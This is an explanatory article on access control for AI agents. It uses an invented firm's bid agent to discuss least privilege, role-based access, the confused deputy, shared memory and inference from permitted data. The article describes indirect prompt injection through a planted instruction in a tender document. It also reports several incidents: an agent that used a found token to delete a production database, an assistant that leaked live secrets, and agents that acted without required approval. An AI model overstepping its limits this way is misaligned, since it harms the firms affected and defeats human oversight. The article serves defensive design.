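# Access control for AI agents: roles, attributes, purposes, data lineage and trade-secret protection

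## How access control works and what an AI agent changes

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may use which information, and what they may do with it. It has usually applied to employees with logins and to programs whose code people wrote and can inspect. Organisations now also give access to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. For example, it may search a mailbox, query a database, draft a document from what it found and send the result to a customer. Each step needs a credential that some system will accept.

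If nobody decides what an AI agent may access, it can reach whatever its credential opens, and any resulting problems may be hard to spot. Guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents with excessive permissions that approve payments, change contracts or steal sensitive data while looking legitimate in the audit logs. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Access control also matters legally, because a company that wants a court to treat its price model as a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

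The running example is an invented firm with five systems, three kinds of employee and one AI agent, the bid agent, which drafts proposals for customers.

| System | Salesperson may open | Finance analyst may open | Engineer may open | Bid agent needs | Bid agent's account opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Contracts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
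| Price model | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Source code | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Design files | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The bid agent logs in through a service account, a login that belongs to software and has its own permissions. This account can access all five systems, which is more access than the job requires and more than any employee has.

### Requests, decisions and enforcement

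Every "yes" in the table means that a subject has permission to perform an operation on a resource. The subject is the person or program that makes a request. The resource is what the subject wants to use, and the operation is what it wants to do with the resource, such as read, change, delete or send it. A permission is a rule that allows one operation on one resource, so the finance analyst may have permission to read the price model but not to change it.

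Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the two in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses. When the bid agent opens the source code, authentication has worked because the account is genuine, but somebody has authorised that account to do too much.

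Suppose the bid agent asks to read last year's contract with a customer. The contract system first authenticates the account. An enforcement point, the component that checks a request and can block it before it takes effect, then holds the call while a decision component identifies the call's resource and operation and compares them with the permissions in force. The decision may depend on the subject's role, attributes of the request, the purpose of the request, or labels attached to the data. The enforcement point then allows or refuses the call.

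*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) implements a version of this path for agents. Each permission pairs a resource, written as a route down a tree, with an action. For example, the resource Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15) with the action "read" covers reading that day's calendar entries. When an agent calls another program or accesses a web page, AC4A intercepts the call and computes the permissions it needs. It subtracts what each granted permission covers from that set and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the bid agent needs to read contracts from 2025 and 2026 but has permission to read only those from 2026, the 2025 contracts remain and the call fails. Permission to write to the 2025 contracts would not help, because AC4A runs the subtraction separately for each action.

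Sharma and Grossman treat the agent as untrusted, but their guarantee depends on each application mapping calls to resources correctly and on whoever grants permissions choosing the right ones. Information can also leak through permitted access. For example, an agent that is allowed to see this week's calendar but not next week's can still infer next week's meeting from an entry marked "weekly".

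Two principles for setting up such a system have their classic wording in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also helps auditors, because fewer programs could be responsible when somebody misuses a privilege. For the bid agent, least privilege means access to three systems instead of five, and probably read-only access to the price model.

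Complete mediation is the principle that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised. Designers can make a system faster by remembering the result of one check and reusing it for later requests, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted them to be sceptical of this because a remembered result goes stale when somebody's authority changes. The principle also depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

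Another rule on the same list is to start from no access by default and add permissions for stated reasons, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give the bid agent access to contracts, the agent fails and someone soon complains. If the administrator instead starts from full access and forgets to exclude the design files, proposals go out as usual and nobody has a reason to check.

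### Tools, accounts and tokens

An agent acts through tools, which are operations that the software around the model makes available to it, such as "search contracts" or "send email". A connector links the agent to another system and has its own credential and scope. Some connectors, including the bid agent's, use a service account. Others use delegated access, in which the agent acts for a named user and can do only what that user may do. Under delegated access, a salesperson's bid agent could not open the price model. That would be safer, but the agent would be unable to price a bid.

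The credential is often an access token, a piece of data that one server issues and another accepts as proof of authority. The token's scope is the range of operations it covers. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the two most relevant standards in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Model Context Protocol gives agents a uniform way to discover and use outside tools and data. For authorisation, it relies on OAuth, an older standard for generating, protecting and delivering tokens.

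Scopes in these standards are coarse, and a token can omit details that are in the policy. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, describe a user who allows an agent to send one approved summary to one person, Alice. This is a grant, meaning part of the user's authority handed to the agent under stated conditions. The written policy correctly limits the agent to that summary and that recipient, but the system then issues a token that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail server validates the token and will deliver any message to any recipient.

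Zhou and Zhang put the requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is then the set of effects those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions only if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

A message to Bob is in the left-hand set but not the right-hand one, so the condition fails even though every component worked correctly. Controls that block too much still satisfy the condition, but they also prevent some useful work. The left-hand set is close to what security staff call effective permissions, meaning everything an agent can actually do at a given moment, regardless of the written policy.

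In practice that set tends to be large. Sharma and Grossman describe access for current agents as all-or-nothing. To have an agent add one calendar event, the user must give it access to the whole calendar interface, including the power to change or delete existing events. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, likewise found that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. They quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors a task requires, which is a manual form of least privilege and depends on people remembering to do it.

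### Prompt injection

Excess access matters more because agents may do things their users didn't ask for. One reason is prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts text into a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text in directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in material the agent will read later, such as an email, a web page or a tender document.

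Operating systems can partly prevent a similar problem by marking a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data an attacker supplies cannot run as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why language models have no reliable equivalent. Instructions and data arrive together in the model's context, and an agent is useful partly because it picks up new instructions as it works. For example, it has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool. If asked to summarise one entry in a bug tracker, it may sensibly also summarise another entry that the first depends on. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction comes from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have trouble establishing the source.

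Training models to ignore planted instructions helps but does not guarantee protection. A check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that even perfect refusal would not be enough, because an agent that acts on data must be influenced by it. A misleading example in a tool's description can lead the agent to make a bad call without giving it any instruction.

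Access control limits what a successful prompt injection can do, but it does not prevent the injection itself. Suppose a customer's tender document contains a hidden instruction for the bid agent to attach the firm's design files. If the agent's permissions are limited to three systems, it may well try, but the enforcement point blocks the attempt. The agent's current account would let the files go out. A hidden request for the profit margins in the price model is harder to stop, because the agent needs that model for its work and permission to read it does not restrict where the figures may go afterwards.

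### What changes when the subject is an agent

After reading the public comments on its concept paper, NIST concluded that many of the identity and authorisation problems with agents have plagued identity management for decades. Giving an account access to five systems for a job that needs three would be a mistake with any program. But Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that come from the way agents work.

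**An agent is given permissions before its plan is complete.** A phone app has a developer, a fixed purpose and code that an analyst can read to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. An agent has only a short instruction from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, saying that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy, which is secure but loses what the agent had learned. Or it could adjust the policy while untrusted text is still in the context, which is riskier.

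The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that must write a report from approved records. It could process them on the firm's own machines, or fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task can be done without them. So they apply the test earlier, when the agent chooses a plan. The agent should look for a plan π that is good enough for the goal and whose required permissions A(π) fall within the permissions G it already has, or A(π) ⊆ G. The system should propose a wider grant or a more modest result only if the agent finds no such plan.

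That is sound, but an agent may have to look around before it can compare plans. The bid agent cannot identify which old contracts are relevant to a proposal until it has read the customer's record. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and treating any expansion as a separate request. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

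**Text can influence an agent without having any authority over it.** Suppose the grant lets the agent send a report to a partner firm's contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both are relevant text in the same context. The agent can use the directory to fill in a detail that the user left open, but copying in Bob would be a new disclosure, which only somebody with the power to widen the grant can approve.

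Restricting the form of an answer does not solve this. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries almost no information, but a "yes" can still cause confidential data to be released. Protection therefore depends on whether the source had the authority to answer.

**Withdrawing permission doesn't undo what an agent has already queued or copied.** Suppose a manager approves a proposal on Monday, the bid agent queues it for Friday, and the manager withdraws the approval on Wednesday. The check on Monday was correct, but the approval needs to be checked again on Friday before the agent acts. Similarly, if an administrator closes the agent's access to the price model, the agent still has any figures it stored earlier.

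Delegation and retries add to the problem. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with authority to buy a single item passes the job to two others, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the firm gets two items. The same can happen with one agent if a purchase goes through but the confirmation never arrives and the agent tries again. Revoking the agent's permission before it retries prevents the second purchase, but doesn't cancel the first order or show whether it went through.

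Saltzer and Schroeder had already raised the problem of an owner revoking access to a file while somebody is using it. Distributed systems have also long had remedies for repeated requests. The usual one gives each operation an identifier so that the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. This works only if a retry repeats the same request, but an agent may reword the request, split it in two or switch tools. If the bid agent's email to a customer times out, the agent might upload the proposal to the customer's purchasing site, where the mail server's duplicate check has no effect.

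## How an agent's access comes to exceed any employee's

An agent's access can exceed an employee's in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

- A single agent's account may open more than any employee's account does. This is true whenever no employee has all the permissions the account has, which an administrator can check by comparing lists.
- Several agents may reach more between them than any employee can, even if each one's access is narrow. This becomes a practical problem when something lets them pool their access, such as a shared memory or another agent that can instruct them all.
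- An agent may combine readings it had permission for into a conclusion that nobody had clearance to know. This can happen even if the agent's permissions match those of the employee using it.

### Counting the bid agent's access

The bid agent's account can open five systems, while each employee can open two. The gap is wider if we count the pairs of systems each can combine. The salesperson can combine customer records with contracts, the finance analyst contracts with the price model, and the engineer source code with design files. Each employee can therefore combine one pair, three in total, while the agent can combine all ten possible pairs.

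The agent's job requires only one of the seven pairs that no employee can combine, because it has to look at the customer's record and the price model together to price a bid. The other six all involve source code or design files, which have nothing to do with proposals. The fault in the current setup is the agent's access to those two systems. If the firm removes that access, the agent can combine three pairs instead of ten. It will still open more systems than any employee and combine one pair that nobody else can, but its job requires this.

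*SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" that extend what agents can do, likewise defines an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. The same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. By this test, an agent with less access than any employee can still have too much. For example, an agent that only summarises contracts doesn't need customer records, even though every salesperson can open them.

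Counting pairs is a crude measure because it ignores the difference between reading a file and deleting it, and gives a pair of nearly empty systems the same weight as the pair that holds customer records and the price model.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can run with the permissions of the person who built it, its own service account, or whoever is using it. Suppose a finance analyst built the bid agent and a salesperson asks it for a proposal.

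| Agent runs with the permissions of | Systems it opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its builder, the finance analyst | Contracts, price model | The salesperson gains the price model, but the agent lacks customer records |
| Its service account | All five | The agent can price the bid, but the salesperson gains three systems |
| Its current user, the salesperson | Customer records, contracts | The salesperson gains nothing, and the agent can't price the bid |

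Somebody may build an agent for their own work and then share it with colleagues. If its connectors still log in as the builder, every colleague who uses the agent can read through it whatever the builder can read.

In an example from *The Data Agent Stack*, The Agent Stack's series on agents that query company databases, an agent returns 42,871 rows in answer to a question. The query is correct, but the agent's service account can read the customer-level table behind it and the person who asked cannot. According to the series, service accounts can still be safe if a trusted component outside the model checks the requester's own permissions at every operation. OpenAI's in-house data agent, as the series describes it, preserves users' own limits in this way. Employees can query only tables they could already open, and if they lack access, the agent flags the limitation or uses another dataset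 they may see.

Let U be the user's permissions and S the service account's. An agent that can use whichever login works has the union, U ∪ S, which contains every permission in either set. An agent held to the intersection, U ∩ S, has only the permissions in both. For the salesperson, the union covers all five systems, while the intersection covers customer records and contracts.

The intersection never gives users more access than they already have, because U ∩ S ⊆ U, but the union can. However, the agent needs everything in T to complete its task, and the intersection lacks the price model. A firm can also end up with the union without choosing it. If the agent reads email with the salesperson's token and queries databases through its service account, each system checks only the login it receives and accepts it as valid.

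Giving the bid agent the finance analyst's access instead wouldn't help, because the analyst can open the price model but not customer records, so no employee in the example has enough access for the agent's task. Presumably the salesperson currently sends the details to the analyst, who sends back a price. The firm could do something similar for the agent with a tool that takes a product and quantity and returns a price without showing the margins. The agent would then have the salesperson's access plus one operation that the firm chose deliberately. A salesperson who requested enough quotes might still work out how the discounts behave.

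Cisco, which sells networking and security products, illustrates the same difficulty with a simpler task. An agent has to order a laptop for a new employee and charge it to the right budget. If the agent acts as the new employee, it can't see the budget or use the purchasing tools. If it takes on the finance manager's role, it can order the laptop, but it can also open confidential forecasts, payroll data and vendor contracts. Cisco uses the example to argue for permissions tied to the task, the tool and the individual transaction, but gives no figures on how often real agents run into the problem.

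The intersection must also include the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. The bid agent might post to a channel that the salesperson, the analyst and the engineer all read. No system is open to all three, so under a strict intersection the agent could post nothing from any of the five systems. The Agent Stack therefore separates permission to query data from permission to publish the result.

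### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked or led into misusing its authority to benefit someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name, which happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, collected statistics on how customers used the language. Staff let the compiler save these statistics by giving it permission to write any file in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer entered the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

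Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Its code had been correct until somebody added the licence. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because customers sometimes had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and the list of sensitive files kept changing.

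Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. The attempt to open the billing file would have failed under the customer's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority did not concern files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct output to it.

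The bid agent has the same two sources of authority. When a salesperson who is not allowed to see the price model asks the agent to include the firm's margin in a summary, the agent opens the model with its service account. The salesperson may not know that the margin is restricted.

Prompt injection is a hostile version of this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes it as text from an untrusted source borrowing the human user's authority. The review therefore recommends that the system check whether the right person authorised each tool call. Checking only that the agent has a valid credential would miss the problem, as it did at Tymshare.

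Capabilities are harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because the compiler's programmers could specify which capability to use for each file, while an agent chooses as it runs and may be influenced by text it has read. If it has one capability for the price model and another for sending email, a planted instruction could get it to use both. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence things it should not.

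### Memory shared between users

Delegated access is supposed to solve the confused deputy problem by limiting the agent to the current user's permissions. This fails if the agent carries information from one user to the next.

Suppose the finance analyst uses the bid agent on Monday, and the agent stores a note that the firm will accept a 12% margin from a certain customer. On Tuesday a salesperson asks how low a margin the firm will accept from that customer, and the agent answers from the note. It never queries the price model, so the enforcement point that protects the model receives no request to refuse. If M is the content of the agent's memory, the salesperson can now learn anything in (U ∩ S) ∪ M, rather than only U ∩ S. As more people use the agent, M can come to include material obtained under each of their permissions.

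*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues showing that information can leak between users through harmless interactions, without an attack. For example, an agent might save a note because the correction in it improved one person's analysis, then reuse the note for everyone, even though it also names a confidential project. The Agent Stack recommends keeping personal, team and company-wide memories separate and reviewing a note before it moves to a wider group. The note could also inherit the price model's labels.

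*GateMem* (2026) tested agents whose memory serves several people, using 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checkpoints. The agents had to give information to users entitled to it, withhold it from others and stop using it after a deletion request. These aims conflicted across a range of memory systems and models. *GateMem* concluded that current memory agents are far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions. Because the episodes are test material, the results don't measure how often workplace agents leak one employee's information to another.

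### Agent sprawl

Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, list "agent sprawl" among the common ways firms fail to protect trade secrets. They warn that as an organisation deploys several agents with overlapping permissions, the agents' combined access can exceed any single employee's. They are lawyers giving practical guidance and offer no case or measurement to support this point. They recommend regular access reviews.

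The firm can satisfy the warning on paper by replacing the bid agent with a sales agent, a finance agent and an engineering agent, each with the same access as the corresponding employee. Together the three agents reach all five systems, but so do the three employees, and nobody thinks a workforce has too much access because its members' permissions add up to everything. The combined access grows when the agents' permissions differ, since two agents with identical permissions reach no more than one of them does.

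Giving agents separate access becomes a problem when an orchestrating agent, which divides a task among other agents, can use the access of all of them. Its own account may not give it access to any data, yet it might be able to get customer records from one agent, margins from another and designs from a third. An administrator who reviewed the four accounts separately would find no fault with any of them. An access review therefore also has to cover which agents can instruct each other and what they return.

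*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) shows what such a review would need to settle. One agent retrieves data from one source, a second agent retrieves data from another, and a third combines the results for a user. Even if both retrievals are legitimate, somebody still has to determine whether the third agent may see both results and whether the user may see the combination. If one agent delegates to another, somebody also has to determine whether the second acts with the first one's authority, its own or neither.

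Tallam adds that access can widen without an attack or a new agent, as staff change teams, old entries stay in the permission system, and someone updates an agent's configuration without reviewing its access. The supporting evidence comes from a production system, and Tallam, who works for Kamiwaza AI, a seller of an enterprise AI platform, calls it preliminary.

### Conclusions from permitted readings

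An agent may also infer restricted information from records it is allowed to read. OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out* summarises an opinion piece that describes a hypothetical agent comparing a banker's calendar with the legal team's. From the pattern of meetings, the agent correctly concludes that an unannounced deal is under way, and it mentions the deal in a briefing for someone who isn't cleared to know about it. Checking each access would not reveal a problem, because the agent has permission to read both calendars.

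*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, makes a useful distinction here. It uses "inference" for cases where a single response lets somebody deduce an undisclosed fact, and "composition" for cases where the fact emerges only from two or more responses. The calendar example is composition. If D(X) is everything one can deduce from source X, composition means that

D(X ∪ Y) ⊋ D(X) ∪ D(Y).

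Two sources together can support conclusions that neither supports alone, but permissions usually cover each source separately. According to the survey, this kind of composition is the outcome most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least.

The bid agent's job requires both the price model, which contains margins by product, and the customer records, which show what each customer buys. Together they show which customers the firm makes most of its money from, which no employee in the example can work out alone. Removing the agent's access to the source code and design files wouldn't change this, so the firm would have to control what the agent does with the result.

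*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) demonstrates composition in a controlled test. For example, one agent might have a table matching names to ID numbers, and another a table matching ID numbers to products. Neither table is sensitive alone, but someone who questions both agents can connect a name to a product, which may reveal something private about the person. Because the researchers split the information so that combining it would be revealing, the test shows that the leak is possible but not how common it is.

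Tallam cites two studies that come closer to real use. In one, attackers split a legitimate-looking request into harmless subtasks that together violated policy. The study reports a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios, but that figure combines four attack methods, including plain data theft, so it doesn't show how often splitting requests works. In the other, agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to named people, again through steps that each looked harmless.

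People draw such conclusions too. An assistant who manages both calendars could guess that a deal was coming. An agent differs partly because it has more combinations available, ten in the example compared with three for the employees. It can also go through far more records than a person would bother to compare. Surapani and colleagues list limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

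### How common over-broad access is

Excess permissions were common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for storing and managing code, had more privileges than they needed. According to the paper, excess permissions persist because their holders mostly don't use them. This is less reassuring with agents, because a planted instruction or a failed first attempt may lead an agent to use permissions that nobody had touched for years.

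The October 2026 survey that Zorz reported covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The 70% figure counts respondents who now leave to AI some decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year before. These could be anything from booking meeting rooms to paying invoices. While 84% said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, 49% could audit every action.

About a quarter of respondents reported that an agent had reached data it shouldn't have accessed, and a similar share said one had connected to a system without security approval. These are the survey's closest measures of excess access, but they don't show whether the agent's permissions allowed the access or a control failed. Only a quarter of respondents named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main AI controls, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security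 vendor, told Zorz that firms plan to restrict agents once they understand them better but rarely reach that point.

Employees are also giving agents access. In September 2026 Clutch, an online marketplace for business services, surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers. According to *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026), 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded. Of the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data. Customer data was the most common kind, at 73%, and 49% reported access to employee or HR data. If that 49% is a share of all successful builders, it is about 30% of everyone surveyed.

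The builders may have included HR staff whose agents read files the staff already used. The reported results don't show how the agents' access compared with the builders' own or who else could use the agents. Although 74% of employees said they knew exactly what data their agents could access, Clutch pointed out that an agent connected to several tools may reach more data than its builder realises. Of the employees, 49% said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have.

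Other figures also come from vendors. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported a survey of 2,000 decision-makers in which 90% of organisations were pressing IT staff to relax security controls so that agents could work unimpeded. The survey was by Delinea, which sells tools for managing privileged accounts and so benefits if firms worry about this. ACS also cited a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how people use its coding agent. Around 20% of new users approved all the agent's actions automatically, and the share rose to more than 40% as users gained experience. This is evidence that people approve fewer actions individually, but it doesn't show that the agent's permissions grew.

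There is better evidence that people give agents too much access and that agents use more than they need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes, but still granted excessive ones. The paper also describes a system that predicts users' decisions, which was right 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Such a system could spare people many permission prompts, but it may grant too much access if it learns from people who do.

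*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents several tools that could each complete a task, some with higher privileges than others. Agents built on a wide range of mainstream models often chose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one was enough, or switched to it after a temporary failure. *FORTIS* (2026) found a similar tendency across model families under ordinary conditions, without an attacker. For example, when a request involved several items, models chose a tool with access across resources, although they could have used a narrower tool once for each item. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

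These are benchmarks, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* used simulated tools instead of live company systems. None of the surveys or benchmarks compares the effective permissions of deployed agents with those of employees at the same firm. So there is no good figure for how often an agent's access exceeds every employee's, how much a typical firm's agents can access in total, or how often deployed agents reveal something by combining information they are permitted to read.

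### Incidents

Reports of "rogue" agents often leave unclear whose permissions made the damage possible. Four recent cases differ on this point.

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and attached backups of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent searched unrelated files, found an access token and used that instead. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control over the company's infrastructure at its hosting provider, Railway.

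PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the team had no idea the token could delete data and that Railway had given no warning, as quoted by The Daily WTF. Railway later restored the data from off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Anyone who could read the file had the same access, so the agent didn't necessarily have more than a PocketOS developer, but it had far more than anyone had meant to give it. An agent's effective permissions include whatever it can do with the credentials it can find, and these permissions won't appear in a list of those granted to its own account.

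*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords. According to the article, the assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaked secrets included production passwords and tokens for HR systems. The article is tagged with a product from NordLayer, a security vendor, so the account may have a commercial source. The case is evidence that an agent read more than its task needed, but it doesn't establish that the agent could read more than the developer whose computer it was using.

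In December 2025, an interruption affected a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon disputed this and blamed a misconfigured role, saying the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

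The accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but they are compatible on access. Gizmodo reported that Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes. In this case it had the same permissions as the engineer and could make the change without approval. The engineer's own access was too broad. Limiting Kiro to permissions that it and the engineer both held would not have helped if those included the dangerous operation. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

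In March 2026, Meta employees had access for almost two hours to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Information, which first reported the case and had seen internal messages and an incident report, wrote that a rogue agent's unapproved action led to the exposure. Ostroff (2026) went further in *Cos. Must Update Protocols To Protect Trade Secrets From AI*, writing that the agent itself exposed the data.

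The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives a fuller account. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who acted on it exposed the data to people who shouldn't have had access. Meta's spokesperson said the agent had done nothing except respond to a question, and that no user data was mishandled.

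The exposure therefore came from a person acting on the agent's advice rather than from the agent's own permissions to open data. This account comes largely from Meta, but it is consistent with what The Information reported from the internal documents. The agent's relevant permission was to post on the forum without approval. Restricting which databases it could open would not have prevented the exposure. Requiring the engineer to approve the answer before it was posted might have, as might requiring a second person to check the employee's change.

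## Role-based access control: permissions by job

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as salesperson, and people or agents with that role get its permissions. When the firm in the running example hires another salesperson, the administrator can assign that person one role instead of setting permissions in each system.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued for using this model in companies and civilian agencies. Military systems restricted files by secrecy level, and the usual alternative let users decide who else could open the files they controlled. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected to the alternative because employees often don't own the information they work with. For example, a hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, but the doctor can't pass that power on to a nurse.

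### The formal model

Ferraiolo and Kuhn allow an operation only if the subject has an active role, the subject is authorised to hold that role, and the role allows the operation. They preferred to control "transactions", meaning procedures tied to the data they use. A bank teller recording a deposit and a supervisor correcting one may need the same read and write access to the same files, so file permissions alone can't restrict each of them to their own task. A tool that gives the bid agent a price without showing the margins would be a transaction in this sense.

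Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave a fuller version with users U, roles R, permissions P and two relations:

UA ⊆ U × R

PA ⊆ P × R

User assignment (UA) records which users hold which roles, and permission assignment (PA) records which permissions belong to which roles. A user can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission.

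Users work in sessions. Each session s belongs to one user, who activates some or all of their roles in it. If roles(s) is the set of active roles, the session's permissions are

perms(s) = ⋃<sub>r ∈ roles(s)</sub> {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}.

Suppose an employee is both a salesperson and a finance analyst. If they activate only the salesperson role in a session, they can open customer records and contracts. If they also activate the analyst role, they can open the price model too. Inactive roles grant no permissions, so someone with a powerful role can leave it off until they need it.

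Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. A sales manager, for example, could inherit everything a salesperson may do. If r′ ≤ r means that r′ is the same role as r or junior to it, the formula becomes

perms(s) = ⋃<sub>r ∈ roles(s)</sub> {p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ ≤ r}.

Inheritance can give a senior role too much access. For example, test engineers may want to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. Sandhu and colleagues solve this by giving the engineers a private role that the supervisor's role doesn't inherit from.

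The last part of the model is constraints, which limit the assignments an administrator can make. A constraint might allow a role only one holder, or prevent anyone from holding two particular roles at once. Permissions in this model can only allow actions, so prohibitions have to be constraints. In 2004 the American National Standards Institute adopted a proposal by Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn as an industry standard, according to NIST.

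The main advantage of roles is that people can review them. Sandhu and colleagues compare roles with user groups in Unix. It is easy to list a group's members, but finding out what the group can open generally means searching all the files, because permissions are stored with each file. With roles, listing the members and listing the permissions should be about equally easy. Sandhu and colleagues also cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. An auditor can therefore study a few role definitions and then mostly check who has joined or left.

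### How an agent gets a role

Sandhu and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" such as robots. The simplest way to apply role-based access control to an agent is to give it its own role. WSO2's *Access control for agents*, the documentation for an identity-management product, explains how to assign such roles. Its example role for a data analysis agent covers data lakes, analytical tools and reporting dashboards, which may be more access than the agent needs for a single task, such as producing one chart.

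An agent with its own role can become a confused deputy, because it has the same permissions no matter who is using it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that if tool calls don't carry the user's identity, the systems receiving them can't enforce the limits on that user's access.

The agent could instead inherit its user's role. As with any delegated access, it could then do only what its user can, so a salesperson's bid agent couldn't open the price model. It would also inherit permissions unrelated to proposals, such as deleting old customer records.

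A third option is for the agent to activate a role for one task and lose it when the session ends. This follows least privilege more closely, but in Sandhu and colleagues' basic model, users choose which of their roles to activate. That is risky when the user is an agent, because a planted instruction might lead it to activate a powerful role. Temporary activation therefore needs a check outside the language model.

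### Roles for tasks instead of teams

In July 2026 Microsoft advised organisations to design agent roles around discrete tasks, not teams or org charts. Its examples include "Read-only knowledge retrieval" and "Create a draft ticket". It also recommended separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and further approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data.

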